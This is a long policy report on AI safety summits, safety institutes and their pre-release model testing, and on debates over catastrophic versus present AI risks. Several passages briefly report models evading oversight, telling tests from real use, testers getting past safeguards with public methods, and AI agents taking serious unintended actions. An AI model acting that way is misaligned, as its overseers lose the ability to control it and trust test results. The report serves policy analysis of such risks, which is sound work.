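| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China | "severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
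| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 at first and 64 later, including China and the EU but not the US or the UK | None | Cooperate on access, jobs and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 88 at first and 91 later, including the US, the UK, China and the EU | None | None; it notes several voluntary projects |

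### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. They added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Attendance was also lower than at Bletchley. But the ministers in Seoul went further on severe risk than participants at any other summit.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints three texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and a statement of intent on safety science, which was meant to link their new safety institutes. The next day, ministers from a larger group agreed the third text, which gave examples of severe risks. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. Another was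 a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

Ministers had recognised that a model might cause harm without any human wanting it to, and that developers would need different tests to detect this risk. A capability test shows only whether a model could deceive its developers if it tried, so they would also need to test its propensity to deceive, meaning whether it tends to try.

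They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. An agreed threshold would have given governments a shared definition of "too dangerous", which the Bletchley Declaration lacked.

Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that China did not adopt the ministers' statement. China did attend, since Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists it among the governments at the ministers' sessions. China gave no clear public reason, but the text relied heavily on cooperation between safety institutes, and China did not have one at the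 time. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and were missing from the Seoul list, and few people would take Ireland's absence as a sign that it was no longer worried about AI. Two months later the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum promised a system to oversee AI safety, so the missing signature is better evidence of China's attitude to this group of countries than of its view of the risk.

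### The companies' promises at Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they included Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as most of the leading American developers. Each company promised to:

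1. publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models
2. set out when a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was adequately reduced
3. explain how it would keep its models below that threshold
4. "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not

The fourth promise goes well beyond the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which required tests but did not specify what should follow a bad result. Its weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments only "as appropriate", so a company that is close to its threshold can change it.

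The signatories did not all understand the commitments the same way. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's head, was encouraged that governments and industry were focusing more on pressing concerns such as misinformation, data security and bias.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. At the end of 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies of this kind, not including Zhipu. Several of the twelve published theirs only in the last days before Paris, which suggests that a public deadline had some effect even without a penalty. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier models later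 made similar frameworks part of legal compliance.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. French officials had told CSIS the year before that safety would be only one of five topics. When delegates met on 10 and 11 February, Donald Trump had been president for three weeks and had revoked Biden's order.

In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories concentrated on bridging digital divides, the UN's development goals and solutions based on open AI models. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities that include avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and making AI sustainable. "Safe" appears in a list of about eight adjectives. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing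 risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention severe or catastrophic harm, or include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

The summit did produce some practical projects. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the summit set up an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI.

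The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement was not practical enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Some critics suspected that Keir Starmer simply wanted to stay close to Trump, but his spokesperson said the government was not aware of the American reasons.

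The Paris statement did not address catastrophic risk, so China's decision to sign it and the American and British refusals are not evidence of how concerned those governments were about that risk. Better evidence of a retreat is that 58 signatories, including most of the governments from the Seoul summit, agreed to a text that left the subject out, and that Vance treated safety as the theme of an earlier conference.

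### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, science and wider access to AI. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its short passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions.

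In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks and of how to address them. In 2026 they reused one phrase from the declaration, noting that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. The endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading AI resources more widely and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI. Companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes as voluntary. These covered better data on how people use AI and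 better tests in more languages, but no company renewed its promise to stop work on a model it could not make safe.

Washington, Beijing and London all endorsed this text. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the final number of countries and organisations at 91, more than three times as many as at Bletchley. The size of the group probably explains some of the change. Most of the new signatories had no frontier developers and had more to gain from affordable computing power than from discussing how American models might escape control. Every sentence also had to be acceptable to all the signatories, including an American government that disliked the term "AI safety".

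For the same reason, the declarations had become a poor guide to what each government believed, and their weaker wording showed only what governments would say together. Four months after endorsing a text that did not mention risk, Trump signed an order directing the National Security Agency to look for dangerous models. In July, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control.

### The scientific report

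Bletchley's most durable product may be the report that participants commissioned from experts on the state of the science of frontier AI, similar to the UN climate panel's assessments. The experts were to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. Bengio chaired the report, and countries, the EU and the UN nominated a panel of advisers. China and the United States both took part at first.

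| Edition | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, just before Seoul | 75 experts; the first shared account of misuse, malfunctions and wider risks to society |
| First full report | January 2025, just before Paris | 96 experts; a new title, the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Two "key updates" | October and November 2025 | Short reports on new capabilities and on safeguards |
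| Second full report | February 2026, just before New Delhi | More than 100 experts; stronger evidence on several risks |

The experts added the updates because a yearly report could not keep up with developments in AI. In January 2025, Bengio had to attach a note about OpenAI's o3 model, whose results on difficult reasoning tests came out after the experts had finished writing.

The International AI Safety Report's findings became more worrying as the summit declarations became milder. Its first two editions reported broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control, and sharp disagreement about future ones. The 2026 edition still judged existing systems incapable of this, but it reported early signs of the relevant abilities. It also noted that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes any reassuring test result less reliable. Several developers,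 it reported, had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Governments paid less attention to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. At Seoul, ministers noted the interim report and looked forward to the final one. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report, and TIME reported that month that the United States had declined to back the second edition. The experts have continued their work even as governments at the summits lost interest in AI risk, probably because the panel does not need every government's approval to publish.

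### Plans for 2027

The series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives equal place to the opportunities of AI and to its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so at least the word "safe" has returned to the programme. The organisers appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

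Britain has more ambitious plans for the G20, a group that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Its leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Sputnik, *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准*, 2026), and Andy Burnham wants them to agree the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Sunak took a similar role in 2023, but Burnham's guardrails include quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, neither of which the Bletchley Declaration required.

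The G20 has advantages over the summit series because it is small enough to negotiate a precise text and includes the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block an agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

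The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and offered its expertise to other countries. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, declined to say whether the presidency would cover attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, or the protection of infrastructure. He said only that the government would share its full priorities after Miami, in a written answer of 27 November published as the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

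## The AI safety institutes

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the British government launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over the research staff of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The US Commerce Department had announced an American counterpart the day before. The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024, and Chinese research bodies introduced a joint association in February 2025. All four study the most capable models, but only the AI Office can compel developers to act.

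### Why testing came before law

In 2023, ministers believed frontier models might be dangerous, but almost everything they knew about the models came from the companies that sold them. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explains the new bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as a response to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to control. A government that tests models early hopes to learn their effects while it can still do something about them.

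The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gives more practical reasons for creating the institute. Developers tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. A tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a chatbot's advice on it is correct, and governments do not want to share that knowledge with a software company.

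An institute was also politically easy to set up, because it needed no Act of Parliament and leading developers supported it. The government argued that laws should wait until officials understood the risks, and the institute would give them that understanding. It could bring a law closer or give ministers a reason to delay one, depending on how they used the evidence.

The department ruled out making the institute a regulator, giving it responsibility for decisions to release models, or having it certify any model as safe. Refusing to certify models is scientifically sound, because tests can prove that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. If a tester fails to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may still be able to do so when prompted differently.

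### The four bodies compared

| | British institute | American institute | EU AI Office | Chinese association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Policy paper presented to Parliament, November 2023 | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | Commission decision, January 2024, and later the AI Act | None published |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce, then yearly funding to the end of the decade if still needed | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Reportedly about €46.5 million at first, from existing programmes | No published budget |
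| Staff | More than 100 specialists | A small team inside NIST, the standards agency | More than 140 planned; 36 in the unit that evaluates models in August 2026 | Drawn from its member institutions |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict sales; the Commission can also fine | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary, usually before release | Voluntary, before and after release | By right, for models on the EU market | No known agreements with developers |

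The United States, home to most of the frontier developers, started its institute with the least money of the three countries that published figures. Britain could afford to recruit researchers from the companies whose models it was testing, though it paid them less than those companies had. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

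China's association is the hardest to compare with the others. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. They introduced it abroad at the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Some members test models, but they did so before they joined, and the association's main job seems to be representing China's safety researchers abroad. The Cyberspace Administration still decides which chatbots companies may release to the Chinese public.

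The AI Office's powers matter most when a company does not want to answer questions. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request from the AI Office, whereas the British institute cannot compel a developer to respond. The AI Office can also examine a model without its developer's agreement, such as one from Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

These powers can also make companies less open. A company that can be fined for its answers will have lawyers write them and will disclose only what it must. It may report an embarrassing weakness to a body that cannot punish it, while there is still time to fix the problem. The AI Act also exempts most work on a model before it goes on the market, so the office may see a new model later than the institutes do, even though they have no such powers.

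Governments could give an AI safety institute a legal right to see a model but no power to punish its developer, though no country has done so. British air accident investigators work in a similar way. They can compel people to give evidence but do not assign blame, and a separate authority regulates the airlines.

### A test before release, step by step

After a slow start, the British institute's early access to new models improved in the summer of 2024. In June Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments had made in April. On 29 August Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the American institute.

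The August agreements provided for access to new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. They were memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do, so a company that withheld a model would have broken its promise without breaking the law.

The developer gives the institute's testers access to a nearly finished model, normally over the internet and without handing over the weights. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may still contain detailed information about them, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal.

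The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes ran separate tests on biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They included AI development because a model that is good at it could speed up work on its successors.

In a typical cyber test, the model gets a computer system with a deliberate flaw and must exploit it to find a hidden piece of text. The US institute used 40 public challenges of this kind. Claude solved 13, and the best comparison model, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 14. A difference of one challenge means very little, so the useful finding was that the new model was no more dangerous in this respect than one already on sale. When the institutes tested OpenAI's full o1 model that December, it solved 18, including three cryptography problems that none of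 the other models had solved.

Such scores go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited the British institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models had improved even faster.

The company learns the institutes' findings before it releases the model, and other parts of government may see them too. In the United States, the institute set up a task force in November 2024 that brings together experts on AI and national security from several agencies, and NIST still convenes it. The public learns the findings last. The institutes published their report on Claude four weeks after its release and their report on o1 about two weeks after.

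Many results are never published. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, but the public has seen reports on only a few. Withholding some details is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Companies may also want to withhold information for their own reasons. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, complained to the prime minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

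The American testers bypassed Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that anyone could find online. The model was already on sale when the public learned of this. Anthropic's decision to release it was defensible, because other companies' models had the same weakness and Claude was not much better than those models at dangerous tasks. But the agreements had no procedure for a model that was too dangerous to release.

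In that case an institute could try to persuade the company, warn a minister or publish its findings. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hoped that companies would respond to the institute's results by "taking action where governments identify potential risks". It did not say what would happen if they refused. An institute that embarrasses a company also risks being denied access to its next model. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but both have an obvious motive to do so because they depend on the companies' goodwill.

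### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose AI safety association did not yet exist, was not a member. Governments and charitable foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and the members adopted a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

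The institutes also reported on a first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, partly because Meta had published its weights and nobody needed the company's permission. The testers mainly wanted to know whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test, and they found that small choices in the set-up could change the score. Until testers solve this problem, a government cannot safely rely on another country's results.

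The network continued after the American institute changed its name. In December 2025 the members renamed the network too, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one. That count is probably too high. They link to the announcement of an agreement at Seoul in May 2024, in which ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate, but some of those countries had no institute. The institutes' shared software is better evidence of cooperation. Several national institutes, including the American one, run tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software, which makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's work.

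The network cannot obtain models for its members, and it could not protect one member's access from another member. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from the British institute, although both governments had helped found the network.

### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Britain had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement a few days earlier. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

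Much of this was old work under a new label. The 2023 founding paper already covered weapons and cyber attacks, and it put both safety and security within the institute's scope. The criminal misuse team was new, although the paper had mentioned cyber crime.

The main loss was in what the department had called societal impacts, a field that included bias, discrimination, privacy and trust in institutions. It was one of four testing priorities in 2023, but in 2025 the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some work in the field continued, and the AI Security Institute later published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

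The institute kept loss of control, another of the original four priorities. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, but two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind. A government can use that figure to estimate how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with a capability it has just seen in a closed one.

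The institute's stated mission also became more modest. The AI Safety Institute promised on its *About us* page to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The AI Security Institute now aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. The work is nearly the same, and the same staff continued to do it.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The move may matter more than the institute's new name. It gave the institute no new powers but put it in the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

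The institute also had an accident that summer. Narayan told Parliament that it was one of three organisations, with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Staff stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and began to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run. Narayan thought that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. Testers have to give a model some opportunity to cause harm to find out whether it can, and testing stronger models is riskier.

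### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute changed more. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

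Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and the tests of whether AI systems could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The center also had to examine foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This was a real change of mandate, because the old institute had tried to build common standards with other countries.

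The center's published work changed accordingly. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were inferior to American ones in performance, cost and security. The security findings were useful to anyone thinking of using the models. But the center belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business, so its comparisons of American and foreign models need independent confirmation more than its tests of American models do.

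For almost a year, the center seemed likely to remain marginal to American policy. After Anthropic announced Mythos, NIST published new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms. This gave the center agreements with five leading developers, compared with its predecessor's two. The new terms also allow tests in classified settings, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had described the center's evaluations as unclassified.

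In the May announcement, NIST described the center as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. Four weeks later, Trump's executive order put the director of the NSA in charge of the most important decision, which models need special handling.

The center can still test models, and it may matter more than the NSA on biological risks, because it has experience with them and the order limits the NSA's task to cyber. But the order moves the American system further from the original idea of an institute. In 2024 the public could read how the testers had reached their conclusions, though it might have to wait a few weeks. When the NSA assesses a model, the developer may learn the result, but other scientists cannot check the test.

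### Who sees a model first

In September 2026, the White House asked for a US review of new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. This strained the British system more than any disagreement with a company. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The office wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received new models. A senior official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

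Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and offered it only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

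The American argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation that has it is another place someone could steal it from. But the British institute had tested such models for two years, and its results had helped American companies fix them. A 17-day delay is also long in this field, because a test that starts after release can no longer influence the decision to release.

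According to The Straits Times, the reversal signalled a softer stance in Washington on international safety work, and Trump's new task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. But the British institute still had no right to see a model, so it could lose access if Washington's stance hardened again.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary access is no guarantee, and it wants a statutory power of access to models. That power would help if a company selling its models in Britain were reluctant to grant access. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. If an American order ever conflicted with a British one, an American company would probably obey its own government.

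Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access to models. It could help private British firms become trusted testers, turn Inspect into an industry standard, and develop ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. They admit that helping firms become trusted testers would go beyond the institute's current job as a security research body. Their plan is a sensible precaution against another dispute, but private testers also need access to models and have less influence over developers than a government does.

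On 29 November the institute sent Prime Minister Burnham a letter about AI that helps to build its successors. The next day Burnham read MPs passages in which the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed how uncertain this was (Byrne). He thanked Rishi Sunak for founding the institute and called it a global asset. The Prime Minister's Office then offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluations, which they could decline.

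## Whether catastrophic risk displaced other concerns in official texts

In November 2026 Andy Burnham warned MPs about losing control of AI, a subject that many researchers had wanted governments to discuss less. In 2023 these researchers argued that attention to extinction and rogue AI was distracting governments from current and near-term problems: discrimination, loss of privacy, worse jobs and the market power of a few companies. They also argued that this focus suited the large developers, who would rather talk to ministers about a distant catastrophe than about their own data and staff.

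Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that research reports from company laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In June 2023, the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses extreme risks, criticises that demand as dismissive. Few critics explained how the distraction worked, but Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one subject can crowd out the rest.

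Defenders of the warnings replied that the total attention paid to AI was not fixed. A dramatic danger can draw people to the subject and leave them interested in its duller problems, or it can take their attention from matters unrelated to AI instead of from other AI risks. They also pointed out that governments had added new risks to their texts without removing the old ones.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded in early 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. It thought these fears must not distract policy-makers from more immediate risks such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

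The charge is hardest to support where it concerns large companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and gives reasons to doubt several of them. For example, talk of existential risk may have increased hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then worried people. Large companies also disagreed with each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted powerful models licensed, while Nick Clegg of Meta complained in November 2023, much as the critics did, that speculative predictions were crowding out more immediate challenges.

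### Five official texts

The table shows how five texts from 2023 and 2024 address each risk. "Duty" means that companies have a legal obligation related to the risk. "Work" means that governments ordered or promised research, tests, guidance or spending. "Named" means that they only mentioned the risk.

| Text | Discrimination | Privacy | False content | Jobs | Cyber attack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
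|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British response, February 2024 | Work | Work | Work | Work | Work | Work | Work |
| Executive Order 14110 | Work | Work | Work | Work | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| EU AI Act | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty, for hiring and managing staff | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| China's Interim Measures | Duty | Duty | Duty | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bletchley Declaration | Named | Named | Work | Named, as a field where AI is in use | Work | Work | Work |

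All five texts cover discrimination, privacy and false content. Only China's Interim Measures leave out catastrophic risks, although their ban on content that endangers national security is broad enough to cover some content that would help someone carry out an attack. On a simple reading, the defenders were right that governments had added new risks while keeping the old ones.

A fairer test is to compare each text with what the same government wrote before. The AI Act is the best text for this comparison because its 2021 draft is public. In 2023, while lawmakers were adding duties for the most capable models, they also strengthened the rules on present harms. They banned the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and they banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. They also required public bodies and some companies to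 assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it.

In the United States, none of the protections in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022 dealt with job losses or market power. President Biden's executive order a year later dealt with both, so official attention to two of the critics' subjects grew when they had expected it to shrink. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that hypothetical harms were diverting legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

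The critics' case is stronger if concerns are judged by whether they led to binding rules instead of whether the texts mentioned them. Biden's order imposed new legal duties on companies only for the three catastrophic risks, while it addressed discrimination, privacy and jobs through guidance and studies. His authority to impose those duties came from a defence statute, which would have been a strange basis for rules on tenant screening. Discrimination in hiring was also already illegal, whereas no federal law dealt with a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

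Of the official texts, the Bletchley Declaration most supports critics who say catastrophic risk displaced other concerns. The governments that signed it mentioned bias and privacy but planned joint research only on frontier-model risks, which included disinformation.

Christodorescu and colleagues think that ChatGPT shifted the attention of policy-makers in Washington from harms caused by the use of AI to risks that emerge from what models can do. This fairly describes the difference between the Blueprint and the reporting duty. But a focus on models does not necessarily mean a focus on distant harms over present ones. For example, deceptive content, which they list among the main subjects of the order and of bills in Congress, was already a problem.

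### What AIR 2024 counted

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers more documents than the table, and does so more systematically. Researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech, Harvard and other institutions collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, along with 16 policies in which nine developers set out what users may not do with their models. They went through every line by hand, without language models, and noted each risk a document explicitly mentioned. They then grouped these risks from the bottom up into 314 detailed risks, 45 broader categories, 16 groups and four main types.

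European rules cover 23 of the 45 categories, and so do Chinese ones. For Biden's order the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also announces seven categories that all three jurisdictions share, but then lists ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe operation of autonomous systems
- advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
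- violation of specific rights
- unauthorised breaches of privacy
- misuse of sensitive kinds of data
- discrimination
- other unlawful activities

Most of these are subjects the critics themselves raise. Only the unsafe operation of autonomous systems comes close to loss of control, and it mainly concerns machinery or infrastructure that runs without a person in charge. However, a shared list can contain only what all three governments mention, and China's binding rules barely cover catastrophic risk, so the subject was bound to be left off.

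The number of categories is also a poor measure of priorities. Of the 314 risks, 145 concern law and rights, partly because the researchers counted each combination of three kinds of discriminatory activity and 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, as a separate risk. This produced 60 risks of discrimination, while a weapon that could kill thousands of people might count as one risk.

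A mention of a risk may also have no legal force. The European total of 23 categories includes mentions in the non-binding introductory notes to laws. The total fell to seven when the researchers counted only the uses that the AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, though this narrower count leaves out the Act's duties on the most capable models.

Biden's order warned against AI that harms workers, but none of the 16 company policies in the study covered the subject. The White House therefore paid more attention to labour than the companies did, at least in writing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since these policies set rules for customers, and few customers need an AI company's permission to lay people off. The study also excluded the companies' own frameworks for dangerous capabilities, so it cannot show how developers balanced catastrophic risk against other concerns.

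Later studies used language models to read many more documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It found that security, robustness and governance failures received more coverage than socioeconomic and environmental risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose collection of about 1,000 documents is also mostly American, lists privacy among the five most covered risks and the centralisation of power among the five least covered.

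The critics were therefore right that official texts say little about concentrated power. But harm from many AI systems interacting, a newer worry of safety researchers, is also among the least covered subjects, so both camps had concerns that were neglected. Both studies combine documents from before and after ChatGPT, and neither can show that one subject displaced another. Their source archive also usually excludes general laws, such as those on discrimination or competition, which makes older concerns look less protected than they are.

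### Mentions in parliaments

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries. Mentions rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,557 mentions of AI in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. Its 2023 figure is lower than the one in the earlier series because it counts several mentions in one session as one and covers a slightly different group of countries. The two series therefore cannot be combined to cover 2022 to 2024, though both show growth.

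These figures allow a rough test of the finite-attention argument. If no mentions in 2022 concerned catastrophic risk, it would have needed more than 928 of the 2,175 mentions in 2023, or about 43%, for all other subjects together to get fewer mentions than the year before. If some 2022 mentions did concern it, the necessary share would be higher still. It is hard to believe that legislators in 80 countries devoted that much of their discussion of AI to catastrophe. Other subjects probably lost some of their share of the debate but got more mentions in total.

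The counts cannot confirm this, because a keyword search does not record what a speaker said about AI. A member who praises a local start-up is counted the same as one who warns of extinction. The counts also don't show that ChatGPT caused the rise, because mentions had been growing since 2016.

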